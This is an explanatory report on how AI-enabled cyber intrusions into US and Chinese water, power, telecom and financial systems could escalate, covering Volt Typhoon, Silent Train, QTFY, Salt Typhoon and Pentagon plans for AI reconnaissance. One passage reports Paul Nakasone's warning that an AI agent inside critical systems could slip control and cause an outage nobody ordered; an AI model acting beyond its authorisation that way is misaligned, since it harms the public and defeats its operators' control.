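# How AI-enabled cyberattacks on water, power and financial systems could escalate between the United States and China

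## Critical infrastructure, cyber intrusion and escalation explained

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or the economy, such as water, power, telecommunications and finance. Computers run almost all of it. Someone who breaks into those computers may be able to read their data or stop the service. The United States and China each accuse the other of such break-ins. AI models can now do part of the work of breaking in. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that AI companies' security analyses show criminals and state-associated groups using AI tools in cyber operations.

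The feared sequence begins when an intruder gets into the network of a utility or a bank. The intruder then shuts down the service, deliberately or by mistake. A government concludes that a rival government was responsible and retaliates, perhaps by means other than a cyberattack. The sequence can stop at any step, and many intrusions go no further than stealing data.

### Office computers and the computers that run pumps

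A water company has two kinds of computer system. Its information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and payroll. Its operational technology (OT) controls physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes the basic unit of OT as a control loop. A sensor measures something and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target operators have set, then sends a command to a valve, motor or switch. The loop runs continuously, and each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

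In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a piece of equipment directly. In a town's water tank, for example, a sensor reports the water level. The PLC starts a pump when the level drops below a set mark and stops it when the tank is full. Another PLC may add treatment chemicals in proportion to the water flowing past. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) gives both tasks as examples in *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert that followed an attack on a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Staff there took the affected system offline and ran the equipment by hand, and CISA knew of no risk to the drinking water. Where staff can operate equipment manually, a hacked controller need not interrupt the water supply.

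Office IT and OT also need to be protected differently. Office staff worry most about who can read or alter their data, and restarting a computer takes a few minutes. Plant operators put human safety first, and they often cannot restart a controller without halting the process. According to NIST, operators may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead and test each software update thoroughly before they install it. OT equipment also stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office machines. Flaws therefore tend to remain unfixed for longer in a plant.

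OT was once isolated, but owners have since connected much of it to their business networks for remote access and reporting. The seriousness of a break-in on a utility's business network is therefore hard to judge from a headline, because the intruder may be one step from the pumps or may have no route to them.

Finance differs from water and power because an attack on it targets IT rather than physical equipment such as pumps. An attack on a clearing house, which settles payments between banks, does harm by making records wrong or unavailable.

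These sectors also depend on one another. NIST points out that a large blackout can halt water treatment, refineries and pipelines because they all draw on the grid. An attacker who intends to cause a limited failure may be unable to contain it.

### Spying, pre-positioning, disruption and damage

Espionage means copying information while the system keeps working. The US government says that a group of hackers Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon does this inside telephone carriers for China. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping access to a network in peacetime in order to be able to disrupt it in a crisis. Disruption stops a service but leaves the equipment usable, as in the blackout that hackers caused in Ukraine in 2015. Physical damage breaks the equipment itself. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malicious software that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010.

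A victim notices a blackout or a wrecked machine, even if the cause takes time to find. Espionage and pre-positioning are much harder to tell apart, because in both cases the victim finds an intruder who got in quietly, studied the network and tried to stay.

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, an essay by the political scientist Ben Buchanan on his 2017 book of the same name, explains why the overlap is so large. A government can keep a missile at home until it wants to use it, but a serious cyberattack usually requires access to the target in advance, reconnaissance inside it, and sometimes tests on a replica. Few of the tools can be quickly redirected at a different target. A state that wants to be able to disrupt an enemy's grid in a war must therefore break in well before it starts, even if it wants that ability only as a deterrent or as one of many contingency plans.

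Buchanan points out that states also break into foreign networks to defend themselves. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe how the US National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. The agency learned the operators' past victims, next targets and tools. An intruder on a sensitive network could therefore be stealing secrets, preparing an attack or seeking early warning to defend its own side, and the technical traces may be much the same in all three cases.

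A spy agency that gains access to a network to collect information can later use that access to disrupt it, if its orders change. Spying can also cause disruption by mistake. Syria's internet went down in 2012, and Syrians who lost their connection had no way to know why. In an interview with Defense One (2017), Buchanan recalled that, by Snowden's account, the cause was a bungled attempt at espionage.

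Investigators can try to infer an intruder's purpose from its choice of target and its conduct over time. A small water utility, for example, holds few secrets that a foreign intelligence service would want. US agencies reasoned along these lines in 2024, in CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, when they concluded with high confidence that the group known as Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning for China, a charge Beijing denies. The intruders had chosen infrastructure of little intelligence value, renewed their access over several years, and done very little with it beyond collecting logins and learning the layout. This inference is strong, but it relies on a long record of behaviour, and a government that found a new intruder during a crisis might have only days to judge its purpose.

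### Terms for how a conflict grows

Attribution is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion, and on whose orders. Technical evidence may lead to a known group of hackers, but connecting that group to a government's decision usually also takes secret intelligence, which officials may not want to publish. Sometimes there is no public attribution. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reported that when the FBI warned on 5 December 2026 of AI-enabled campaigns against several infrastructure sectors, it did not identify who was behind them.

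Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Vertical escalation means harsher action, such as moving from spying to causing a blackout, or from a blackout to an air strike. Horizontal escalation means widening the conflict to new kinds of target, new regions or new countries. One act can do both. If a government responded to the loss of a military network by shutting down a rival's banks, it would be taking harsher action and extending the conflict to civilian targets.

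Deterrence is the effort to persuade an adversary not to act, either by threatening punishment or by making success unlikely. In Axios' *The Big One*, a set of interviews with former officials and security experts, Paul Nakasone, who formerly led both the NSA and US Cyber Command, said other states know the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. That threat depends on attribution, since an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear it. Pre-positioned access is hard to use as a deterrent because it frightens nobody while it stays secret, and the victim can start removing it once they find it.

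The offence-defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with those a defender needs to prevent it. People commonly think cyberspace favours the attacker. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, a summary of Buchanan's book, lists some of the reasons: networks are highly interconnected, they have many points to defend, and an intrusion can be almost instant. But Buchanan also describes tailored attacks as slow to prepare, which is evidence against this view, at least for attacks meant to do precise and serious harm.

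A security dilemma arises when steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel threatened and respond in kind. John Herz described the problem in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s, according to a roundtable on Buchanan's book at the International Security Studies Forum (ISSF). The danger grows when technology seems to favour the attacker, because waiting then looks risky. The usual example is Europe in 1914. Buchanan argues that network intrusion makes the dilemma especially severe, since each side has defensive reasons to break into the other's networks and neither can prove that to the other.

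Scholars disagree about whether the discovery of a cyber intrusion could push a crisis between the United States and China into armed conflict, a question Ben Buchanan and Fiona Cunningham examine in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020). Some think a state might respond to such a discovery with force. Others have looked for evidence that cyber capabilities make crises worse and have found little.

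### Who is involved

China's People's Liberation Army has a Cyberspace Force. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, runs its own operations and, according to US prosecutors, often uses private contractors. The American counterparts are Cyber Command, which conducts military operations on networks, and the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence from communications. On defense, CISA and the FBI help victims and investigate intrusions.

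These American bodies own little of the infrastructure at risk. NIST notes that many critical systems are in private hands, and that thousands of public and private utilities and rural cooperatives supply the country's electricity. Local governments run many of the water systems. The first evidence of an attack will often be on a company's or town's network, and staff there must notice and report it before anyone in Washington can consider a response.

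AI laboratories are newer to this list. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models can work as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. A laboratory that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off customers. It cannot do this when other people run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Nakasone told Axios that a state that had broken into systems critical to food or water supplies could lose control of an AI agent there and cause an outage it had not ordered.

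During a confrontation between the United States and China, a third party could cause an outage that officials at first blame on the wrong country. An Iran-aligned group called CyberAv3ngers carried out the Aliquippa attack, taking partial control of a booster station, according to Business Insurance's *CISA warns water authorities about hacking attempts* (2023). Western governments hold Russia responsible for attacks on Ukraine's grid, and former CIA director Michael Hayden told Axios that Russia could be the source of a very large attack because Moscow is "more desperate" than Beijing. Criminals also break into hospitals and utilities for ransom.

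### Why analysts think of Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan arms and leaves open whether it would fight for the island. This dispute seems more likely than any other to bring the two militaries into direct combat, so most studies of cyber escalation between the two countries assume a crisis over Taiwan.

In such a crisis, American forces would have to cross the Pacific through ports and airfields on the West Coast, in Hawaii and on Guam, a US territory with large bases. Those bases rely on civilian electricity, water and telephone lines. *Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, argues that China's intrusions are meant to hold this infrastructure at risk, both to delay American forces or keep them away and to weaken the public's confidence that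 the government can protect essential services. The military reasoning makes sense, since even a few days' delay could matter to an invasion. The reasoning about public confidence is weaker, because a blackout that Americans blamed on Beijing might make them more willing to fight.

A crisis over Taiwan would also change how American officials interpret an intrusion. In a quiet year, they could treat Chinese hackers in a port's network as another case of spying, but if China were gathering an invasion fleet, they might take the same intrusion for the start of a war.

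### "Super intelligence" in American documents

Since autumn 2026, US federal documents have often used "super intelligence", or SI, in place of AI. The change comes from President Donald Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so the new term covers the same systems. The State Department adopted the wording in emails, speeches and job titles but did not change legal language or historical records, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*. Several agencies still use both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

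In its December warning, the FBI used "SI-enabled campaigns" to mean attacks carried out with the help of AI tools. Researchers and AI companies, however, typically use "superintelligence", written as one word, to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities.

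## What access the United States and China hold in each other's infrastructure

Most public evidence about peacetime access to civilian infrastructure concerns Chinese hackers in American networks, and much of it concerns one group, Volt Typhoon. In May 2023 Microsoft reported that the group had been breaking into critical infrastructure on Guam and elsewhere in the United States since mid-2021. Microsoft thought the group was building the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. On the same day CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published a joint advisory warning that the hackers were "living off the land", using the administrative tools already on a victim's computers instead of malicious software that a scanner might catch.

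### Volt Typhoon and the first takedown

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI assessed that Volt Typhoon was pre-positioning itself on IT networks, from which it could launch "disruptive or destructive cyberattacks" in a major crisis or conflict. The co-authors of the warning included the Energy Department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Transportation Security Administration, which have responsibilities for power, water and transport (CISA, 2024). Hernandez lists those three sectors and communications as infiltrated in *Joint Fact Sheet Warns of Volt Typhoon Threat to Critical Infrastructure*.

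Officials gave no total number of victims. According to Hernandez, they had still not determined the full extent of the break-ins when they issued another fact sheet later that year. The agencies referred to IT networks, which also leaves it unclear whether the intruders could have reached any operational technology (OT). Public documents seldom clarify this.

The group took over routers in American homes and small offices and passed its traffic through them, so that intrusions run from China seemed to come from ordinary American addresses. Researchers called this relay network the KV botnet (a botnet is a set of hijacked devices under one controller). It had been running since at least February 2022, according to *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026).

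In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's authorisation, deleted the hackers' software from the routers and took steps to stop the routers from rejoining the botnet. The Justice Department announced the operation the following month and said it involved hundreds of routers in the United States. *Silent Train* (2026), by Lumen, the telecommunications carrier whose researchers discovered the botnet, puts the number in the thousands. The department counted only American routers, which may explain the difference.

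The operation took away Volt Typhoon's cover but did not remove the group from any utility it had already entered, because each utility had to find and expel the intruders itself.

### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon had begun building a replacement before the FBI acted. Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, first saw the new system in regular use in November 2023. The team tracked it for three years, warned victims privately, and described it in public on 28 October 2026 under the name Silent Train.

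Silent Train is a method in which operators link a few hijacked devices into a chain, use it against a chosen target, then clean up and discard it, whereas the KV botnet was a standing network. Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, that the group could assemble a new chain in under two minutes. He said Silent Train is hard to disrupt "because there isn't one network to take down". The FBI's method in 2023 depended on a known set of routers to clean, and by the time a court had approved a list of Silent Train devices, the group would be using others.

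Over three years, Lumen's Black Lotus Labs notified hundreds of Volt Typhoon victims, which Lumen's summary describes as affected customers. They include telephone carriers, defence contractors, universities and IT firms as well as water, energy and transport companies, so the figure is not a count of breached utilities. Kapko's article also reports that hundreds of victims were notified, but the summary above it says the group infiltrated "hundreds of critical infrastructure networks". The true number of victims could be larger than Lumen's figure, because one carrier can observe only part of the internet, and Horka cautioned that the observations are not "a complete census" of the group's activity. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Energy Department facilities and utilities were among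 those affected.

Lumen found that the hackers concentrated on Hawaii, California and Texas. Hawaii and California fit the theory that the hackers are preparing for a war over Taiwan. Texas fits it less well, though it has large military bases and many defence firms.

### The QTFY seizure

American officials exposed a separate Chinese operation on 26 August 2026, when the Justice Department and the FBI seized three internet domains belonging to a group known as QTFY. The group operated from a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology. Its customers included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army, according to an FBI affidavit that the department unsealed the same day.

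QTFY had been active since 2018, and the FBI had been investigating it since at least 2019. According to court records cited in *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* (Kapko, 2026), the group broke into three of the Energy Department's national laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024. Officials said it had also entered the Justice Department, NASA and the Federal Reserve. It tried and failed to break into the Senate in March 2026 and an election system in June.

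Court records clearly tie QTFY to intrusions at the Energy Department, but the evidence that it breached power companies, rather than only targeting them, is less definite. Kapko lists utilities among the organisations QTFY targeted, and The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* lists power companies among the victims. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the group used its tools to scan power and telecommunications firms in 2024, in a campaign that took data from more than 300 organisations worldwide. Scanning is a search for weaknesses from outside, so a scanned company was not necessarily breached.

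American officials allege espionage in this case. The FBI's Brett Leatherman described a company that sells "stolen data and hacking services" to Chinese military and intelligence agencies. The NSA (2026) did not allege sabotage in its statement on QTFY. Damon Rouse of Black Lotus Labs, which helped with the takedown, told Cybersecurity Dive that this was "a classic espionage campaign" and that the team had seen no destructive components.

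In February 2026 QTFY targeted an American water district. In WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory Warns of China-Linked Threat Group QTFY Targeting Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an analyst at the water industry's information-sharing centre compared the group's methods to pre-positioning. A water district holds few secrets, which supports the comparison, but the group's scanning platform ran more than two million tasks in a single day of 2024, and scanning on that scale will find small utilities even if no customer has asked for one. The comparison would be stronger if investigators had found that QTFY stayed in the district's network and studied it, as Volt Typhoon did elsewhere.

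QTFY's business model is perhaps more worrying than that one target, because a contractor that finds a way into a power company can sell that access to an intelligence service that wants documents or to a military that wants to be able to cause a blackout.

Uren counts this as the third Chinese relay network that American authorities had disrupted since December 2023, after KV and Raptor Train, which served a different group. Uren describes a cycle in which the United States discovers and disrupts a network and China rebuilds. A sister network of KV has more than doubled in size since the 2023 takedown. An NSA (2026) release of 23 April, issued with British and Australian agencies, had already warned that several China-linked groups were using such networks on a large scale.

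### Preparation for sabotage or spying

The American case that Volt Typhoon is preparing for sabotage was first based on the group's long, quiet stays inside small utilities. Lumen's researchers also point to geography and the choice of victims, which they see as evidence of a deliberate effort to keep access to the systems that support defence, logistics and communications, especially during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific.

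The hackers' effort to stay hidden supports this case a little. Horka pointed to sessions averaging about four hours, extensive cleanup afterwards and constant work on new ways to get in, all before the group had done anything to its final targets. Someone who wanted one set of documents could have copied them and left, but spies also like to keep a good source, so persistence alone isn't proof.

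Lumen's list of victims also supports the espionage reading, because defence contractors, government networks, satellite operators and universities with military ties all hold information that a foreign intelligence service would want. In 2024 American agencies could argue that the known victims had little worth stealing, but this is much less true of the wider group that Lumen describes. The hackers also repeatedly targeted the central systems that administrators use to manage a whole network, and an intruder who controls one can read much of the network's data or shut down much of the network.

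*China admits to being behind Volt Typhoon cyber activity* (Cyber Daily, April 2025) reported that Volt Typhoon had caused no disruption. This is weak evidence about whether the group was spying or preparing for sabotage, because both a spy and a saboteur ordered to wait for a war would avoid causing an outage.

Preparation for sabotage explains the access to water and power companies better than espionage does, but espionage explains the access to contractors and universities at least as well. One group can do both. The access does not show that Beijing has decided to attack, because militaries prepare for many wars that their governments hope to avoid. The Jerusalem Post's *China’s cyber foothold in US infrastructure exposes major vulnerability* reports that the retired American admiral Mark Montgomery described Volt Typhoon as access that China could exploit in a future crisis.

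The distinction between the two purposes may also matter less to China than to the United States. Pusztaszeri and Harding argue in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* that China sees no hard boundary between peace and conflict and runs continuous low-level operations below the threshold of war. If they are right, a Chinese officer might regard keeping access to an American port's network as routine peacetime work.

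### The Geneva meeting

China may also want the United States to know about the access. *Strategic Substitution*, an article in *International Security*, traces the idea to 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake. It argues that China then turned to cyberattacks and other information-age weapons to gain coercive leverage over the United States.

Silent Train fits this theory poorly, because intruders who wanted to send a message would not have worked so hard to erase their traces. But once the Americans had found the intrusions and published their findings, Chinese officials could use the discovery to send one, and they may have done so in Geneva in December 2024.

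In April 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on a half-day meeting between Chinese officials and a delegation from the outgoing Biden administration. Security Affairs' *China admitted its role in Volt Typhoon cyberattacks on U.S. infrastructure* quotes the *Journal* as reporting that Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's Foreign Ministry, indicated that the hacks of U.S. infrastructure resulted from American military backing for Taiwan. Neither Wang nor his colleagues directly said that China was responsible, but most of the Americans present took the remarks as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

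The remarks startled the delegation because American officials were used to hearing their Chinese counterparts blame the campaign on a criminal group or accuse the United States of the same, according to Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*. Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, thought no official would acknowledge the hacking, even in private, unless instructed to by the top of Xi Jinping's government, WLS-AM (2025) reported. If so, Beijing meant the remarks as a signal.

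Cary's reasoning assumes that Wang did acknowledge the campaign. Headlines saying China had "admitted" it go further than the *Journal*'s own sources, one of whom called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" in a passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. Wang may have meant only that support for Taiwan has consequences, or the Chinese side may have been happy to let the Americans believe in a threat, whether or not it had ordered the intrusions. The public account also comes from unnamed people on the American side. The meeting therefore adds some support to the technical findings that China is responsible, but it would not be sufficient evidence without them. It is better evidence that American officials now connect intrusions at water utilities with a war over Taiwan, and would do so in the next crisis.

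### China's denials and its accusation over the time centre

China publicly denies any part in Volt Typhoon. Its National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and the state news agency Xinhua have called the group a disinformation campaign by American intelligence agencies. Chinese diplomats used to say in private that a criminal gang was responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the public account because it implies that the intrusions were real.

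A good deal of evidence contradicts the claim that the intrusions were invented. Microsoft and Lumen each traced the activity using their own view of internet traffic, four allied governments co-signed the first advisory, and a court authorised the router operation. The public evidence about who employs the hackers is weaker. Much of the intelligence that would tie the group to a particular Chinese agency is secret, and Microsoft and Lumen both sell security services to American customers. A sceptical reader in Beijing could accept that someone broke into these networks and still ask for proof that the Chinese government ordered it.

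China's most detailed recent accusation against the United States came on 19 October 2025, when the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had attacked the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre generates and maintains Beijing Time, the standard time for the whole country. Power grids, telephone networks and payment systems need their clocks to agree, often to within a tiny fraction of a second.

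According to Fortune (2025), the ministry alleged that in 2022 the NSA exploited flaws in the messaging service of an unnamed foreign phone brand to steal information from the phones of the centre's staff. The ministry also alleged that the agency used 42 types of "special cyberattack weapons" against the centre's internal networks.

*Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, reports the ministry's warning that such an attack could have caused communications failures, disrupted the financial system, cut power, paralysed transport and even made space launches fail. The ministry did not claim that any clock had gone wrong.

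If the account is accurate, Chinese investigators face the same problem the Americans face over Volt Typhoon. Reading staff members' phones is ordinary spying, but an intrusion into the centre's own networks is harder to classify as either spying or preparation for disruption. A time service seems to have little to steal, so Chinese officials could reasonably suspect preparation for disruption. American agencies reason the same way about intrusions into small water utilities. But precise timing matters for missiles and satellites, and a foreign intelligence service might only want to know how good China's is.

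The accusation against the NSA relies on statements by Chinese state bodies, which makes it harder to assess than the American findings on Volt Typhoon. It is still plausible, because breaking into foreign networks is part of the NSA's job.

### American doctrine and the Pentagon's plans

The United States openly claims the right to operate inside other countries' networks. Since 2018 its military has followed a policy called "defend forward", which means confronting hostile hackers before their operations reach American systems, on foreign systems if necessary. The Snowden documents had already shown the NSA doing this to Chinese hackers. The national cyber strategy that President Trump released on 6 March 2026 makes offensive operations a prominent part of deterring rivals.

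Doctrine shows what a military is willing to do, but not where it has done it. RAND's *Creating Selective Overmatch* has the same limit. The study, which began at the request of an official at Cyber Command, is about how the United States should position its military cyber forces against China. The request shows that officials are thinking about the problem, but the study is advice from outside the government, not a record of operations or an order to begin them.

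In late February 2026, the *Financial Times* published the most specific public report on American plans. It said the Pentagon was in talks with leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids, utilities and sensitive networks. Automated reconnaissance here means using AI to map a network and look for flaws with little human direction. According to OODA Loop's summary, *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations*, the tools would find weaknesses that the military could later use to get further into those systems and degrade them in a conflict. The plans also covered other adversaries.

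The findings would go into American war plans, according to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*, which cites the same report. The Pentagon had not yet chosen the participating companies. It was asking AI companies to allow military use of their models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI, Google and xAI had reportedly agreed, while Anthropic held to two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. Neither exception would obviously stop the military from using a model to map a foreign power grid.

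This report of talks relied on unnamed sources and does not establish that the tools were built or that American hackers are inside any Chinese utility. But the purpose it describes is similar to that of the pre-positioning American agencies accuse Volt Typhoon of. A person familiar with the Pentagon's position defended the idea as "a response to what's coming out of China and the lack of guardrails".

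Beijing replied within days. Asked about the talks, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the United States had been carrying out cyberattacks and "pre-positioning against China's critical infrastructure even before the development of AI" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Mao also objected to Washington asking technology companies to serve its military aims, and promised to protect China's networks "with all measures necessary". "Pre-positioning" is the term Washington uses in its own accusations against China, but Mao offered no evidence and named no Chinese utility that American hackers had entered.

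Cyber Command and the NSA have since set up a joint task force to work out how to use commercial AI models safely on their most secret networks. The Decoder, citing Politico, reported that the immediate reason was the arrival of models that find security flaws faster than the best human hackers. The work could serve defence, espionage or attack.

Public evidence of American operations in Chinese infrastructure is far weaker than evidence of Chinese operations in American infrastructure. Government advisories, court-authorised seizures, an FBI affidavit and the observations of private companies document Volt Typhoon and QTFY. The evidence on the American side consists of a published doctrine, leaked documents more than a decade old, one newspaper's account of a plan, and accusations from the Chinese government, which has an interest in making them.

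Some of this difference may come from who can publish their findings. American companies carry and protect a large share of the world's internet traffic, and they have commercial reasons to expose Chinese hackers but few to expose American ones. The Chinese government decides what Chinese utilities and security firms may reveal. An American foothold in a Chinese power company could therefore go unreported for years, either because nobody had found it or because Beijing preferred to watch it quietly. The thin public record is poor evidence for judging whether the United States holds little access or as much as China does, and Chinese military planners are unlikely to assume it holds little.

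## Intrusions into telephone carriers and the internet backbone

The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separate networks whose owners agree to carry one another's traffic. The backbone is the part that carries data over long distances. It consists of high-capacity fibre lines, the routers that join them, and the buildings where companies connect their lines. Telephone and cable companies own much of it. Mobile calls, bank payments and a utility's links to its remote sites often depend on the same equipment, so an intruder there can affect far more people than one in a single water company.

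### How networks choose routes

A router is a computer that reads the destination of each piece of data and passes the data to another router closer to that destination. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to share which destinations they can reach. A network announces its blocks of internet addresses to its neighbours, the neighbours repeat the announcement to theirs, and each router picks a path from the announcements it receives. Networks mostly accept these announcements without verifying them. If a network in one country announces addresses that belong to a company in another, some of the traffic meant for that company may go to the first country instead.

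An intruder who controls a carrier's routers can copy the data that passes through them. Encryption protects the contents of most web traffic, but the intruder can still see which computers were in contact and when. Ordinary phone calls and text messages are less protected because the carrier can access their contents.

The same control could let an intruder disrupt traffic, since a router can discard traffic as well as forward it. Accidents give some idea of the effect. Madory's *Beyond Their Intended Scope* describes how a routing error at one company, which shields websites from floods of junk traffic, affected networks around the world. Engineers can usually withdraw a bad route once they notice it, but this would be harder if an intruder had locked them out of their routers.

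### Salt Typhoon

The best-documented intrusion into American carriers became public in September 2024, by which time the group known as Salt Typhoon had probably been at work for one to two years. The group breached at least nine telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Lumen's researchers tracked Volt Typhoon, so a skilled security team was not enough to keep the hackers out.

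The hackers reportedly obtained call and message records, which show who contacted whom and when, for more than a million people, most of them around Washington. In a few cases they also got recordings of calls. Their targets included Donald Trump, JD Vance and staff of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. They also reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, as Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* recounts, and copied some of the information there. This may have been the most valuable information they took, because a foreign intelligence service that knows which numbers the FBI is tapping may learn which of its agents are under suspicion.

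Later counts are much higher than nine, but they measure different things. The figure of nine covers only American telecommunications companies. Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025) reported that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations of the group's interest in their systems, which does not mean the group had breached them. In the same week, SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) gave a figure of more than 200 American companies, while other accounts said the 200 were spread across all 80 countries.

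US officials attribute the campaign to China's Ministry of State Security. The public evidence links it to the ministry through private contractors. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese technology company, for direct involvement. That August, agencies from 13 countries named three Chinese companies as suppliers to units of both the ministry and the People's Liberation Army. The agencies said that data from carriers, hotels and transport companies let Chinese intelligence follow its targets' communications and movements. This evidence ties the campaign more firmly to the Chinese state than to one ministry. China's Foreign Ministry dismissed the allied findings as disinformation, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing contests House Salt Typhoon report as Congress weighs a wider cleanup*.

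It is unclear how fully the carriers have removed the hackers. Verizon and AT&T said in December 2024 that they had contained the intrusion. T-Mobile caught the intrusion early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues found a compromised system in a data centre and cut its cable, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026).

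In 2025 the FBI's Brett Leatherman told CyberScoop that the Salt Typhoon hackers were "largely contained" and "dormant" (*Top FBI cyber official*). Dormant hackers are still inside the network, and Leatherman added that the longer they stay, the more ways they create to keep their access. In February 2026 another FBI official, Michael Machtinger, called the threat "still very, very much ongoing" (CyberScoop, *FBI*, 2026). He was talking about Chinese intelligence in general as well as Salt Typhoon, so his remark does not show that hackers remain in any particular carrier. Outsiders cannot easily check whether they do. That same month Senator Maria Cantwell complained that Mandiant, the security firm that had assessed Verizon's and AT&T's networks, had not handed over its reports.

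In June 2022, a report commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks, but the agency withheld it from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that earlier publication would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. This is doubtful because the hackers may have been inside the carriers within months of the report. Former officials also told Gallagher that the hackers used one weakness the report described for early scouting, but not to get in.

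The general case for standards is stronger because, according to Machtinger, intruders still get in through "the most basic vulnerabilities". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates carriers, has nevertheless rolled back the safeguards it adopted after the hacks. Senators have proposed a voluntary security framework with independent certification (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks*).

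### Chinese carriers inside the American network

A company can also place its equipment close to another country's internet traffic by renting space in a data centre and connecting to other networks there. *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan report of 4 August by the House Select Committee on China, covers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, three state-owned carriers that did this. Between 2019 and 2022 the FCC denied or revoked their licences on national security grounds. Its orders limited the services they could sell but did not require them to remove equipment or disconnect from other networks.

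China Telecom had equipment at ten sites in seven metropolitan areas, and China Unicom had it in roughly ten data centres. China Mobile's records listed 39 connection points across 27 facilities. Staff in China or Hong Kong handled much of the engineering for these networks. Defense One reported that China Telecom's American subsidiary kept no traffic records of its own, so its employees could not tell whether the parent company had changed a route through equipment in the United States.

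The committee also looked for a connection to Salt Typhoon. It examined the routes to 58 groups of internet addresses that CISA had linked to the hackers' servers, checking every eight hours from 22 to 25 September 2024, as the campaign became public. China Mobile International's network appeared in those routes at least 192 times. The committee argued that the network had helped keep the servers reachable while American defenders were trying to cut them off. It did not allege that the company's American staff knew about the hacking, and it said the routes did not definitively link the company to the campaign.

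This finding is weaker than it sounds because a large carrier appears in the routes to many servers, most of them harmless, and the committee did not report how often China Mobile appeared in routes to ordinary servers in the same places.

A second finding has a similar weakness. Over the same four days, China Telecom's American network tended to send more routing announcements when Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company blacklisted by the US government, did too. The correlation was 0.53, where 1 would be a perfect match. But the two networks connect directly, and networks routinely pass on their neighbours' routing changes, so some correlation is normal.

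Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, objected that the report showed no causal link between the carriers and the hacks. That objection is fair, and the committee largely conceded it. Li also said that published analyses by Cisco, Microsoft and a Singaporean regulator had found no technical evidence that the hackers used Chinese carriers' infrastructure as a stepping stone, according to ComplexDiscovery. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), the *Global Times* article that carried Li's comments, reported more broadly that the claims lacked a factual basis. That goes too far, because the companies' own subpoenaed records list much of the equipment.

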